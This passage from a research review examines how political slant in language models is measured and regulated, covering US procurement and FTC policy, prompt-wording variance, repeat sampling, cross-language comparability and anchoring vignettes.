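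Hall similarly distinguishes questions with a known answer, such as the speed of light, from most political questions, where people must add their values to the facts. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told the *Post* that neutrality is only one value people care about, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable groups. Many scholars go further and argue that a middle position is itself political because it tends to benefit the stronger side. Budak would like companies to disclose their values so that users know what they are using.

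OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in 2023 that personalisation was the solution because "neutral" means different things to different people. This makes each user the reference point for neutrality, which may satisfy people but also allows a model to tell a conservative and a liberal different things about the same policy.

### What US rules require

President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" in July 2025. It sets out two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be accurate and objective, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts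 those judgements or can readily find out about them.

The order leaves neutrality undefined, and its reference to intention is difficult to test, because the evaluations measure only what a model writes.

In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. They must put the two principles into new contracts for language models and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask about training outside the United States, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo gives pairs of political prompts as an example of such a test.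 If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

The memo doesn't set a passing score or prescribe a test, so a vendor could submit results from whichever kind of evaluation its model does best on. Andrew Hall complains in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that the administration has not yet explained what counts as ideological bias, how to measure it, or what would keep the policy from turning into censorship by the government.

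The memo exempts national security systems and will lapse in December 2027 unless the director extends it. Agencies have begun to carry it out. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applied it to the department's contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has drafted a standard contract clause. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the June version no longer refers to diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma but still defines the unbiased AI principles at length. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* describes that version as stricter on unbiased AI than the previous one. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, the date of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR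 552.239-7001* (2026).

Those rules apply only to what the government buys. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has proposed a policy that would cover products for the public. In July 2026, its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's answers in ways they wouldn't reasonably expect. Such steering could be illegal even if the company did it to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that the theory could cover companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against specific groups.

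The proposal adds consumers' expectations as another reference point. A company may be able to avoid a charge of deception by being truthful about its model's aims, so an openly conservative chatbot could lean right. None of the four tests measures expectations. The survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall comes closest, but it asked people how slanted an answer was, not what they had expected.

The digital-rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposed statement. It argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment by letting the FTC judge which answers are accurate enough, that it exceeds the FTC's authority, and that its vagueness would let officials put improper pressure on developers. The vagueness objection is strong while there is no agreed measure of slant, because a developer can't know in advance which test an official will use. The FTC had voted 2–0 to seek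 comments on the statement (FTC, 2026). The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since.

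## How much of a measured slant is chance or wording?

Even with an agreed reference point, a slant score has to be reliable. The text of a printed newspaper stays the same, but a language model may answer the same question differently a minute later. Its answer may also change if the user rewords the question, asks for another format, reorders the options or returns after the company has updated the model.

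In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbots (two of them the same Claude model at different settings) to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial), twice a day for 30 days. When a chatbot received an identical prompt twice in a row, its two scores for an action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. The difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger from one day to the next, when the actions also appeared in a new order. Different chatbots mostly differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so asking the same chatbot again produced roughly half as much disagreement as switching to another.

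### Forced answers and free ones

Many early studies gave models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test then places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10.

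Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that used the Political Compass Test on language models. Ten of them told the model that it must pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, four of their ten models never picked one, and the most compliant model did so only 76 percent of the time. When a model didn't pick, it usually replied that it had no opinions, and often gave arguments for both sides. Stronger instructions worked on some models but not others. GPT-4 hardly ever complied, even when told that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die.

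The researchers then reworded the opening of the question in ten ways for two models that did comply, GPT-3.5 and a version of Mistral 7B. When they asked how GPT-3.5 "perceives" the propositions, it scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. Those two results are farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the test's own chart for 2020.

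The answers changed again when Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition, which suggests that the multiple-choice format itself encouraged agreement. The researchers recommended tests that resemble real use, thorough checks of robustness, and claims limited to the setting tested.

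Some of the same team followed this advice a year later in *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). They collected requests for writing help from real conversations with chatbots and removed the topic from each. This left 3,916 templates, which kept the users' spelling mistakes, such as "write me a poeem about". Combining them with 212 political issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, produced 2.49 million prompts. For their own tests, the researchers used 1,000 templates and collected five answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1. Another model then sorted the 5,000 answers for each version of an issue by stance.

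When the prompt named the issue neutrally, each of the eight models gave the same kind of answer at least half the time on more than 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212. Even then, up to half the answers on an issue could take a different stance. GPT-4o-mini's usual answer was neutral or ambivalent on 69 of those 180 issues, which leaves 111 with a clear lean for or against.

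### More wordings or more repeats?

A researcher with a limited budget has to decide whether to ask the same question many times or to write new versions of it. Suppose each answer about an issue gets a score from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and the researcher uses P wordings and asks each one R times. The variance of the average score is

between-wording variance / P + within-wording variance / (P × R).

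The between-wording variance measures how much the typical answer changes with the wording, and the within-wording variance measures how much answers to the same wording differ by chance. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two variances.

Let both variances be 0.10. With 20 wordings and 5 repeats, the total is 0.10/20 + 0.10/100 = 0.006, and the standard error is 0.077. Other designs compare as follows:

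| Wordings | Repeats of each | Answers in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.071 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.045 |

With 20 wordings, going from 5 to 100 repeats takes 1,900 extra answers and adds very little precision, because repeats reduce only the second part of the formula. Doubling the wordings takes 100 extra answers and reduces both parts. If the measured slant were −0.12, the 95 percent range would include zero with 20 wordings, however many repeats the researcher added, but not with 40 wordings and 5 repeats. For a fixed number of answers, using each wording once gives the most precise estimate, but the researcher still needs some repeats to find out how much of the variation is chance.

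Media researchers who can't read a whole year of a newspaper often build a "constructed week" by drawing one Monday at random, one Tuesday and so on, so that a single big story can't dominate the sample. Reading more articles from the same day helps much less, because they all depend on that day's news. Similarly, repeating a question to a language model in the same wording helps much less than asking it in new wordings. Describing a country's press also requires sampling more newspapers, just as a claim about language models in general requires testing more models.

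An analyst who treats all 2,000 answers in the second design as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.01, about a seventh of the correct figure. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found errors of this kind in real evaluations. In applications that rated safety and ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small.

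Wording sometimes matters much less than other choices. In Messing's safety application, the choice of model judge accounted for 44 percent of the variance of the average, while the wording of the prompt on its own accounted for less than 0.5 percent. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot to find out where the variation comes from. Chance can matter more in other tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) asked models for unusual uses of plastic bottles and found that differences between runs of the same prompt explained 11 to 34 percent of the variance.

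The formula also assumes that all the wordings measure the same thing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) treats a paraphrase as a different instrument if it changes what the question measures. Answers to "Should the country admit fewer immigrants?" and "Should the country accept a smaller number of immigrants?" can be averaged together, but not with answers to "Should the country stop illegal immigration?", because someone could answer that question differently without contradicting themselves.

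### The Political Compass in 300 versions

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, returned to the Political Compass Test to measure how much each part of the design matters. They tested eight models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, in 300 configurations that varied along eight dimensions:

- the language, out of 14
- an optional introduction, such as a note that this is a political test
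- the wording of the instruction
- whether the question or the options came first
- the labels of the options, such as letters or numbers
- the order of the options and labels
- the length of a description telling the model to play a political role
- the wording of that description.

The last two applied only when the model was playing a role. The full set has 134,400 combinations, so the researchers chose 300 that covered every setting of every dimension about evenly. They also read the probabilities of the four options from the model instead of sampling one. This let them separate the model's uncertainty within one configuration from the differences between configurations.

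Language was one of the largest influences, often moving a coordinate by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. The wording of the instruction, the labels and the order of the options also had measurable effects. The researchers separately tested storing the model's weights less precisely to save memory, which made the least difference in the larger models.

Option order can make a model appear to have a political slant when it has none. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks distinctly authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues presented the options and their labels in four arrangements, so that a preference for a label or a place in the list would cancel out in the average.

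In some comparisons, letting the model write before it chose an option affected scores more than language did. When Qwen models reasoned and wrote an answer first, they scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than when they chose immediately. Only 12 configurations per model matched exactly, so these estimates are rough. In the same written format, one introduction included an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". It moved the social score towards authoritarian by 0.59 to 3.12 points, and the models agreed more with a statement about racial superiority. Adding an instruction like that arguably turns the test into a different one.

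After averaging, the larger models still scored as libertarian left. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the centre because half of its preferred answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, as one would expect from guessing rather than from moderate views. For Gemma 3 27B the share was about 70 percent on each axis, so the lean was real but not uniform.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers more consistent between runs, but it can also make them more sensitive to wording. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model agrees with a proposition 55 percent of the time in one wording and 45 percent in another. Near zero, it always agrees with the first and always disagrees with the second, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 100. Debevc and colleagues found this trade-off in their larger models as the temperature fell.

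This complicates a result in *Clash of Languages*, in which Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. They measured where passages from neutral requests fell between the same model's arguments for and against. They ran ten neutral prompts once each for every combination of model, language and topic, and differences among those ten passages accounted for 88 percent of all the variation. They attribute this to wording because, in the five models they retested, the share hardly changed at a temperature of zero (86.8 percent, compared with 87.3). But if a low temperature turns chance into sensitivity to wording, some of the original variation could still have been chance. The prompts also asked for different genres and subtopics, so "wording" here includes more than phrasing.

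Ten prompts were enough to measure the overall pattern. Averaged across the models, the scores for each language and topic had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would mean that another set of ten prompts would reproduce them perfectly. The reliability was only 0.40 for one model on one topic in one language, so a claim about a particular chatbot's slant on immigration would need many more prompts.

### Stances that change under questioning

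Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested whether nine models kept the same stance on 24 issues, many of them international disputes, when the prompt changed. They asked each question directly, with an argument for the opposing side, with arguments for both sides, in reversed form, or in translation. They used three paraphrases for each method and took the majority answer as the model's stance.

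The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on 5 issues and Mistral 7B on 19. Presenting an opposing argument changed 45 stances, and reversing the question changed 27. For example, GPT-5 answered that demands for democracy were the main cause of the Arab Spring, then took the opposite view after a brief counterargument. Such a change need not be a sign of instability, since people also change their minds when they hear an argument. The researchers write that DeepSeek never abandoned its pro-government positions on China, but their table shows that two methods changed its stance on human rights in Xinjiang.

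Chance could have produced some of these changes, because the researchers collected only one answer per paraphrase, at a temperature of 0.9. Suppose a model favours India over Pakistan on Kashmir in 60 percent of its answers, whatever the wording. The majority of three answers would then favour India about 65 percent of the time, and two such majorities would disagree about 46 percent of the time. The study would record each disagreement as a change of stance, although the model had not changed. If the model favoured one side in 90 percent of its answers, the majorities would disagree only about 5 percent of the time. Asking each paraphrase several times would have shown which stances were weak and which depended on the wording.

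### When the model itself changes

A model can change between two measurements, and testing more wordings doesn't correct for that. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found sudden, lasting shifts in the answers of models that had no internet access, so new information online couldn't explain them. One shift, on 3 September 2024, affected several Claude and GPT models, particularly their answers about predictions and exit polls. Known updates did not clearly account for it.

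Vasilyev found three such changes in one month, and the chatbots' interfaces showed little or no sign of them. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its scores changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5's scores were markedly more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came out. A researcher who tested it only that week would have found it more moderate than usual.

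An average can also hide a change. Timoneda found that Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its answers to the first question and to the first message pressing it for a view. A later release differed in whom it answered and what it told them, but the difference disappeared from the average if refusals counted as a neutral 5. For example, if 92 of 100 responses are refusals and the other eight all score 8, the average is 5.24, which looks almost neutral even though all eight answers lean the same way. Researchers therefore need to report the refusal rate separately from the average stance.

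Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can repeat that half of the comparison. Researchers can recode old newspaper articles from archives. For a commercial model, the closest equivalent is to save every prompt and answer with the date, the settings and the exact version. Models with downloadable weights are easier to retest because the researcher can keep a copy.

### What averaging can recover

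Despite this variation, averages over many designs often show the same direction of lean for a given model. In the 2024 experiments by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice test. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on parliamentary motions. Rewording the prompt flipped some votes, mostly in smaller models, but the ideological pattern stayed the same. In Vasilyev's test, two chatbots gave the same action opposite signs only about 4 percent of the time.

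*IssueBench* provides similar evidence from more realistic requests. On 17 of the 20 issues with comparable polling from a voting-advice website, the models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters. The website's users are volunteers, and the 20 issues may not represent US politics. But each result rests on thousands of answers, so chance variation in the models' wording is unlikely to explain the pattern.

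Averaging removes only the errors that differ from one design to another. If a researcher never changes the order of the answer options, a model's preference for the first option will remain in the average of a thousand wordings. The average also depends on which designs the researcher includes, and researchers can't sample designs at random because there is no complete list of ways to ask a political question. IssueBench comes closer to a random sample than most tests because its templates come from real users' requests, though only requests in English for help with writing.

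A stable average also predicts any single answer poorly. With both variances at 0.10, as in the earlier example, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.45. If a model's average were −0.2 and its scores followed a bell curve, about a third of its answers would lean right.

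## Do scores from different languages and questionnaires mean the same thing?

With enough question wordings, a researcher can get a stable score for a model in English and another in French. Comparing those scores also requires measurement invariance, which means that the same score has the same meaning in different groups, languages or settings. Survey researchers know well that this can fail, because people in two countries can use the same answer scale differently.

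In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) describe a survey of 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. Respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office.

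The respondents also rated five invented people on the same scale. One of them, Alison, lacks clean drinking water, but an opposition candidate has promised to address this and seems likely to win. Another, Moses, also lacks clean water, but he can't vote and feels that nobody in the government cares. King and colleagues call such descriptions anchoring vignettes. Moses has the same amount of say whoever rates him, so people who rate him differently are using the scale differently. Measured against the vignettes, the Mexicans had more say than the Chinese. 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's.

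*Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI, quotes a formal definition of measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where X is the answer, ξ is the quantity of interest, y is its value and g is the group. If two people have the same amount of say, each possible answer should be equally likely from both of them, whichever country they live in.

Some comparisons need only a weaker form of invariance. Suppose a model's score is a + b × position, plus random error. If b is the same in English and French but a is 2 points higher in French for every model, a researcher can't compare English scores directly with French ones. But apart from random error, the gap between any two models is the same in both languages, and so is their ranking.

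Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance, meaning that scores measure the same thing in every group. According to *GYROval* (2026), an established index of people's values fails the test of invariance across countries, and its creator rejects the strict requirement. Applying that requirement to language models would hold them to a higher standard than some well-known human surveys meet.

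### A vignette check for a language model

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether a test works the same way when models take it in different languages. The usual check compares how people of equal ability in two groups answer each question. This check is hard to apply to models because the language affects how well a model performs.

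Vignettes offer another approach. Suppose a researcher asks a model, in English and in Thai, how free Thai newspapers are to criticise their government, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The model also rates three invented countries:

- In Country A, officials approve every front page and have jailed two editors this year.
- In Country B, newspapers criticise ministers, but the government withdraws its advertising from those that do.
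- In Country C, newspapers criticise ministers every week, and the courts have blocked every attempt to stop them.

Here are two invented sets of Thai results, each of which could be compared with the same English ratings:

| Rated country | English | Thai, first case | Thai, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Country B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Country C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Thailand | 2 | 3 | 4 |
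| Thailand's position | Between A and B | Between A and B | Between B and C |

Thailand gets a higher rating in Thai in both cases. In the first case, Countries A and B also move up a point, so the model is probably just using higher numbers in Thai. In the second, the vignettes' ratings don't change and Thailand's rises above Country B's, so the model rates Thailand itself more favourably.

This method assumes that the model uses the scale the same way for real and invented countries. That would be false if post-training had made the model cautious about real governments, so that it gave Thailand a noncommittal 3 but rated the invented countries freely. The vignettes must also mean the same thing in both languages. Concrete details help because "jailed two editors" is easier to translate than "repressive". The researcher would have to repeat the ratings for every model, because two models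 may use the Thai scale differently.

Questionnaires that ask for agreement need another check, because a model may agree more readily in one language than in another. Researchers can include opposite statements, such as "the state should run the railways" and "private companies should run the railways", and see whether the model agrees with both. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models' answers to such opposites in psychological questionnaires. According to *GYROval*, response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variance in the models' answers, versus 9 to 16 percent in people's. If political questionnaires are similar, a small change in how readily a model agrees could look like a change in its politics.

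### The Political Compass in three languages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French, using the official version in each language. They submitted each proposition separately, four times, at a temperature of 0.5. All five models scored on the economic left in every language, and only GPT-3.5 in French fell outside the libertarian half of the social axis. The models' positions relative to one another were much less stable, as their economic scores show (lower is further left):

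| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

Five models make ten pairs. Between English and Spanish, four pairs switched order on the economic axis and four on the social axis. Between English and French, four switched on the economic axis and five on the social axis. Two unrelated rankings would differ on five pairs on average, so the English rankings were a poor guide to the Spanish and French ones.

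Some of these reversals mean very little. GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 points apart on the English social axis, and another four runs might well have put them in the opposite order. But Mistral went from furthest right on economics in English to furthest left in Spanish, which accounts for all four economic reversals in Spanish. In both languages, its distance from GPT-3.5 was much larger than the variation between runs.

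At least one pair reversed in Spanish, so the language didn't add the same amount to every score. Subtracting one correction for each language therefore wouldn't make these scores comparable.

The official translations might have caused the differences, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the translation program DeepL to produce new Spanish and French versions from the English. The new Spanish wording differed for 55 of the 62 propositions. Twelve of the 13 differences between languages that had not depended on a few propositions remained. The researchers also found ten propositions whose meaning had changed in the official Spanish version. Leaving those out didn't change the direction of any of the clearer differences between Spanish and English.

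They then paraphrased all three versions by translating them into German and back. This had a larger effect on the economic difference between Spanish and English, where a minus sign means that the model scored further left in Spanish:

| Model | Official versions | New Spanish translation | Paraphrases of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
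| Qwen-2.5 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| Mistral Large | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 |

With the official wording, only Mistral was clearly further left in Spanish than in English, but with the paraphrases, every model except GPT-3.5 was. Much of this change probably came from the English version, because paraphrasing moved four models' English scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right. A study that used only one English wording could easily have attributed such a difference to Spanish.

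Scores also differed between languages on a second questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, but not in the same ways. GPT-5.2, Qwen and Mistral scored further left on economics in Spanish, while GPT-3.5's shift to the right disappeared. The evidence that scores depend on language is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Spanish moves any particular model left or right.

### Why another study found little difference

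Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, which match voters with parties. They found no significant overall difference between English and the other languages. The main exception was environmental protection, which models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

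The choice of languages can't explain the disagreement, since both studies included English, Spanish and French. Several features of the designs could:

- Weeber and colleagues tested 15 models for robustness and kept the six that passed at least half the tests. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did not screen their models this way.
- Weeber and colleagues reduced each answer to agreement or disagreement. On the Political Compass, a change from "agree" to "strongly agree" can also move the score.
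- They combined 30 answers to each of several wordings, so the peculiarities of one wording mattered less.
- They had many more statements. Only 18 Political Compass propositions count towards the economic score, so a few changed answers can move it noticeably.

Screening is at most a partial explanation, because GPT-3.5 passed it but still moved the most in the Political Compass study. Weeber and colleagues also found significant differences on particular issues for GPT-3.5 and two other models, although the two studies may have used different releases of it.

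Averaging over models can also hide differences. In the official versions of the Political Compass, the five economic shifts from English to Spanish average only +0.05 points, because GPT-3.5 and Mistral moved in opposite directions. But Weeber and colleagues found few differences even when they tested each model separately, so the choice of statements and the pooling of wordings probably matter too.

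They then trained two models on English party manifestos, once towards the left and once towards the right. The models' answers shifted by similar amounts in all five languages. This counts against Levy Yeyati and colleagues' suggestion that the extra care companies take with English output doesn't carry over to other languages, at least for closely related languages with plenty of training text. It doesn't rule the suggestion out, because the effects of a company's full post-training may not spread across languages as evenly as the effects of training in this small experiment.

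### Questionnaires, referendums and parliaments

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared two measures from Swiss politics. For the first, Barmettler compared models' answers to a questionnaire from Smartvote, a voting-advice website, with those of 184 members of parliament. For the second, flagship models voted on 48 real referendums using the government's official summaries, and Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' recommendations.

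The models generally agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but on the referendums most models agreed most closely with the Centre, a party in the middle of the spectrum. Across the eight flagship models that answered enough questions, average agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower on the referendums than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the centre-right FDP was only 6 points lower.

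Two models contributed to this by rejecting most proposals, whether progressive or conservative. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 and Mistral on 40. Left-wing parties recommended change more often, so a model that tended to vote against any change would look less left-wing on the referendums even if it favored neither left nor right.

Barmettler describes the questionnaire as abstract and the referendums as concrete, but one Smartvote question, about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, is also quite concrete. The questionnaire also allowed "rather yes" and "rather no", while the referendums required a yes or a no. Barmettler argues that this difference could lower agreement generally but not move its peak from the left to the centre.

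A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referendums. The correlation was −0.25, but with only eight models, its 95 percent range is roughly −0.8 to +0.55. The shift in average agreement is better evidence that the choice of measure matters.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* used a much larger set of decisions, with 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. Models voted on each motion's proposed action without seeing the arguments that precede it. The researchers then placed models and parties on the two axes of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties on economics and social values.

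To do this, they used a regression to find the combination of votes that best reproduced the experts' ratings of the parties, then applied the same combination to the models' votes. If parties that experts rate as right-wing tend to support tax cuts and oppose rent controls, a model that votes the same way gets a right-wing score. When the researchers left out one party at a time, the votes predicted 81 to 97 percent of the variation in the ratings.

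The method works well for parties, but a model may combine votes in a way that no party does. In the Dutch results, the models voted most often with left-wing and progressive parties, but they scored about 5 to 6 on the map's social axis, while the progressive parties scored about 1 to 2. The same votes therefore make the models look progressive when measured by agreement with parties and moderate when placed on the map. A model that voted partly at random would probably score away from both extremes on the map, even if its remaining votes had a clear lean.

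In all three countries, GPT-4o mini supported identical motions less often when the prompt attributed them to right-wing parties. A test that names a motion's sponsor therefore measures the model's reaction to the party as well as to the policy.

A shared map does not guarantee that scores from different countries are comparable, either. Dutch and Spanish experts may use the survey's scales differently, just as the Chinese and Mexican respondents did. The survey's researchers have used anchoring vignettes to check for this. The models also voted on Dutch motions in Dutch and Spanish motions in Spanish, so a difference between those results could come from the language, the motions or the party system.

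### When the difference is the finding

For someone ranking models, a difference between languages is an obstacle. For Waight and colleagues, it is evidence of state influence. Their judges compared written answers, which avoids the problem of numerical scales. But a translated question can still carry a different meaning, and the two explanations make different predictions:

| Check | If translation causes the gap | If the information environment causes it |
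|---|---|---|
| Translate the questions again, independently | The gap shrinks or changes | The gap remains |
| Ask about subjects the government has little reason to control | A similar gap appears | The gap is much smaller |
| Ask about invented governments with fixed descriptions | A similar gap appears | Little or no gap appears |
| Add state media to the training text and repeat the same questions | The answers don't change | The answers become more favourable |

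Most of the clearer differences in the Political Compass study remained under a new translation, but that doesn't show that governments caused them, because a model may simply process two languages differently.

The information environment should also predict the direction of a difference. French-speaking and German-speaking areas of Switzerland often vote differently, so if a model had absorbed their politics, its French and German answers should differ in the same direction. Barmettler found that Mistral gave the same answer in all four national languages on only half the referendums, but the differences between the models' French and German answers did not follow those between voters. The study covered 48 referendums, though, so it could easily have missed a weak relationship.

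Asking about other subjects in the same languages is more informative, which is why Waight and colleagues asked about placebo countries. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* used 45 less sensitive images in a similar way, including the standard portrait of Mao. Images need no translation, and the main prompt only asked the model to describe them, so there was little room for translation error. Across all the study's prompts, including text-only questions, prompting in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an answer that advanced the government's account. The effect appeared in all nine models, including the two from outside China.

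The comparison should also stay within one model because language and region of origin are closely linked, as *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out. Ahmed and colleagues narrowed the difference further by comparing simplified with traditional Chinese characters, which keeps the language nearly the same while changing the typical sources.

The strongest check is to change the training text, as Waight and colleagues did when they trained Llama on scripted news. A badly translated question would be just as bad with and without that news, so it can't explain why the answers became more favourable. Outside researchers can't change the training text of commercial models, so they have to combine the weaker checks.

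## Does a language model have a political position to measure?

Researchers who survey voters can assume that the voters had opinions before they were asked. It is much less clear that a language model has opinions before it is asked. A newspaper's editors choose what to print, so anyone can look up its political line in the archive. No editor reads a model's answers before users do, and there is no single edition to look up. "This model leans left" could therefore mean several things, and some of them may not be true of any model.

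### From a concept to a score

Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001) divides measurement in political science into four levels. The first is the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word such as "democracy". The second is the one meaning that researchers choose and define. The third is the indicator, a procedure for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores it produces. The measure is valid if the scores capture the idea in the definition.

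Someone might object to a score of 5 out of 10 for democracy in Mexico before 2000, when the dominant party lost the presidency. They might think the indicator doesn't match the researcher's definition of democracy, or that the definition itself is poor. Adcock and Collier treat only the first objection as a dispute about measurement.

The same four levels apply to the claim that a model leans left:

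| Level | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Political position | People may mean beliefs, behaviour or influence on users |
| Defined concept | A tendency to support left-wing policies | The study defines one thing, but its readers take it to mean another |
| Indicator | The Political Compass Test | The questions cover only part of the definition, or measure something else |
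| Score | −5 on the economic axis | The score depends on the wording, the answer format or the person asking |

Some disagreements about slant are about how to define it, so better measurement can't settle them. A commenter on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises *The Washington Post*'s method of checking whether answers contain arguments from both sides. The commenter objects that a model could always mention both sides and still choose the left-wing policy whenever it had to choose. That model leans left if slant means the policies it chooses, but not if slant means the arguments that users read.

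To check an indicator, Adcock and Collier ask whether it omits part of the defined concept or includes something that doesn't belong. The Political Compass Test includes a proposition about astrology. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) classified six of the test's 62 propositions as non-political. Agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 of the others and the left-wing answer to 20. On the paper's scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), a model that answered "agree" to everything would score (36 − 20)/62, or about +0.26, even if it had no political position.

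Different indicators of the same concept should also agree. Sakhawat and colleagues gave models the Political Compass Test and two other questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8Values. The three economic scores had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, which is good evidence that they measure the same thing. But the Political Compass's social axis had a correlation of only 0.03 with the authority scale of SapplyValues, compared with 0.72 with its scale of cultural progressivism. They conclude that the social axis reflects cultural values more than views on authority. However, the social axis also had a correlation of 0.74 with the authority scale of 8Values, so the mismatch could instead come from the SapplyValues authority scale.

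### Changing who asks

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether a model's score depends on who seems to be asking. In April 2026, they gave six models the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's Political Typology quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. When the prompt contained only the question, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. On the 500 survey questions that most divided Democratic and Republican respondents, 70 to 77 percent of a model's answers were closer to the Democrats'.

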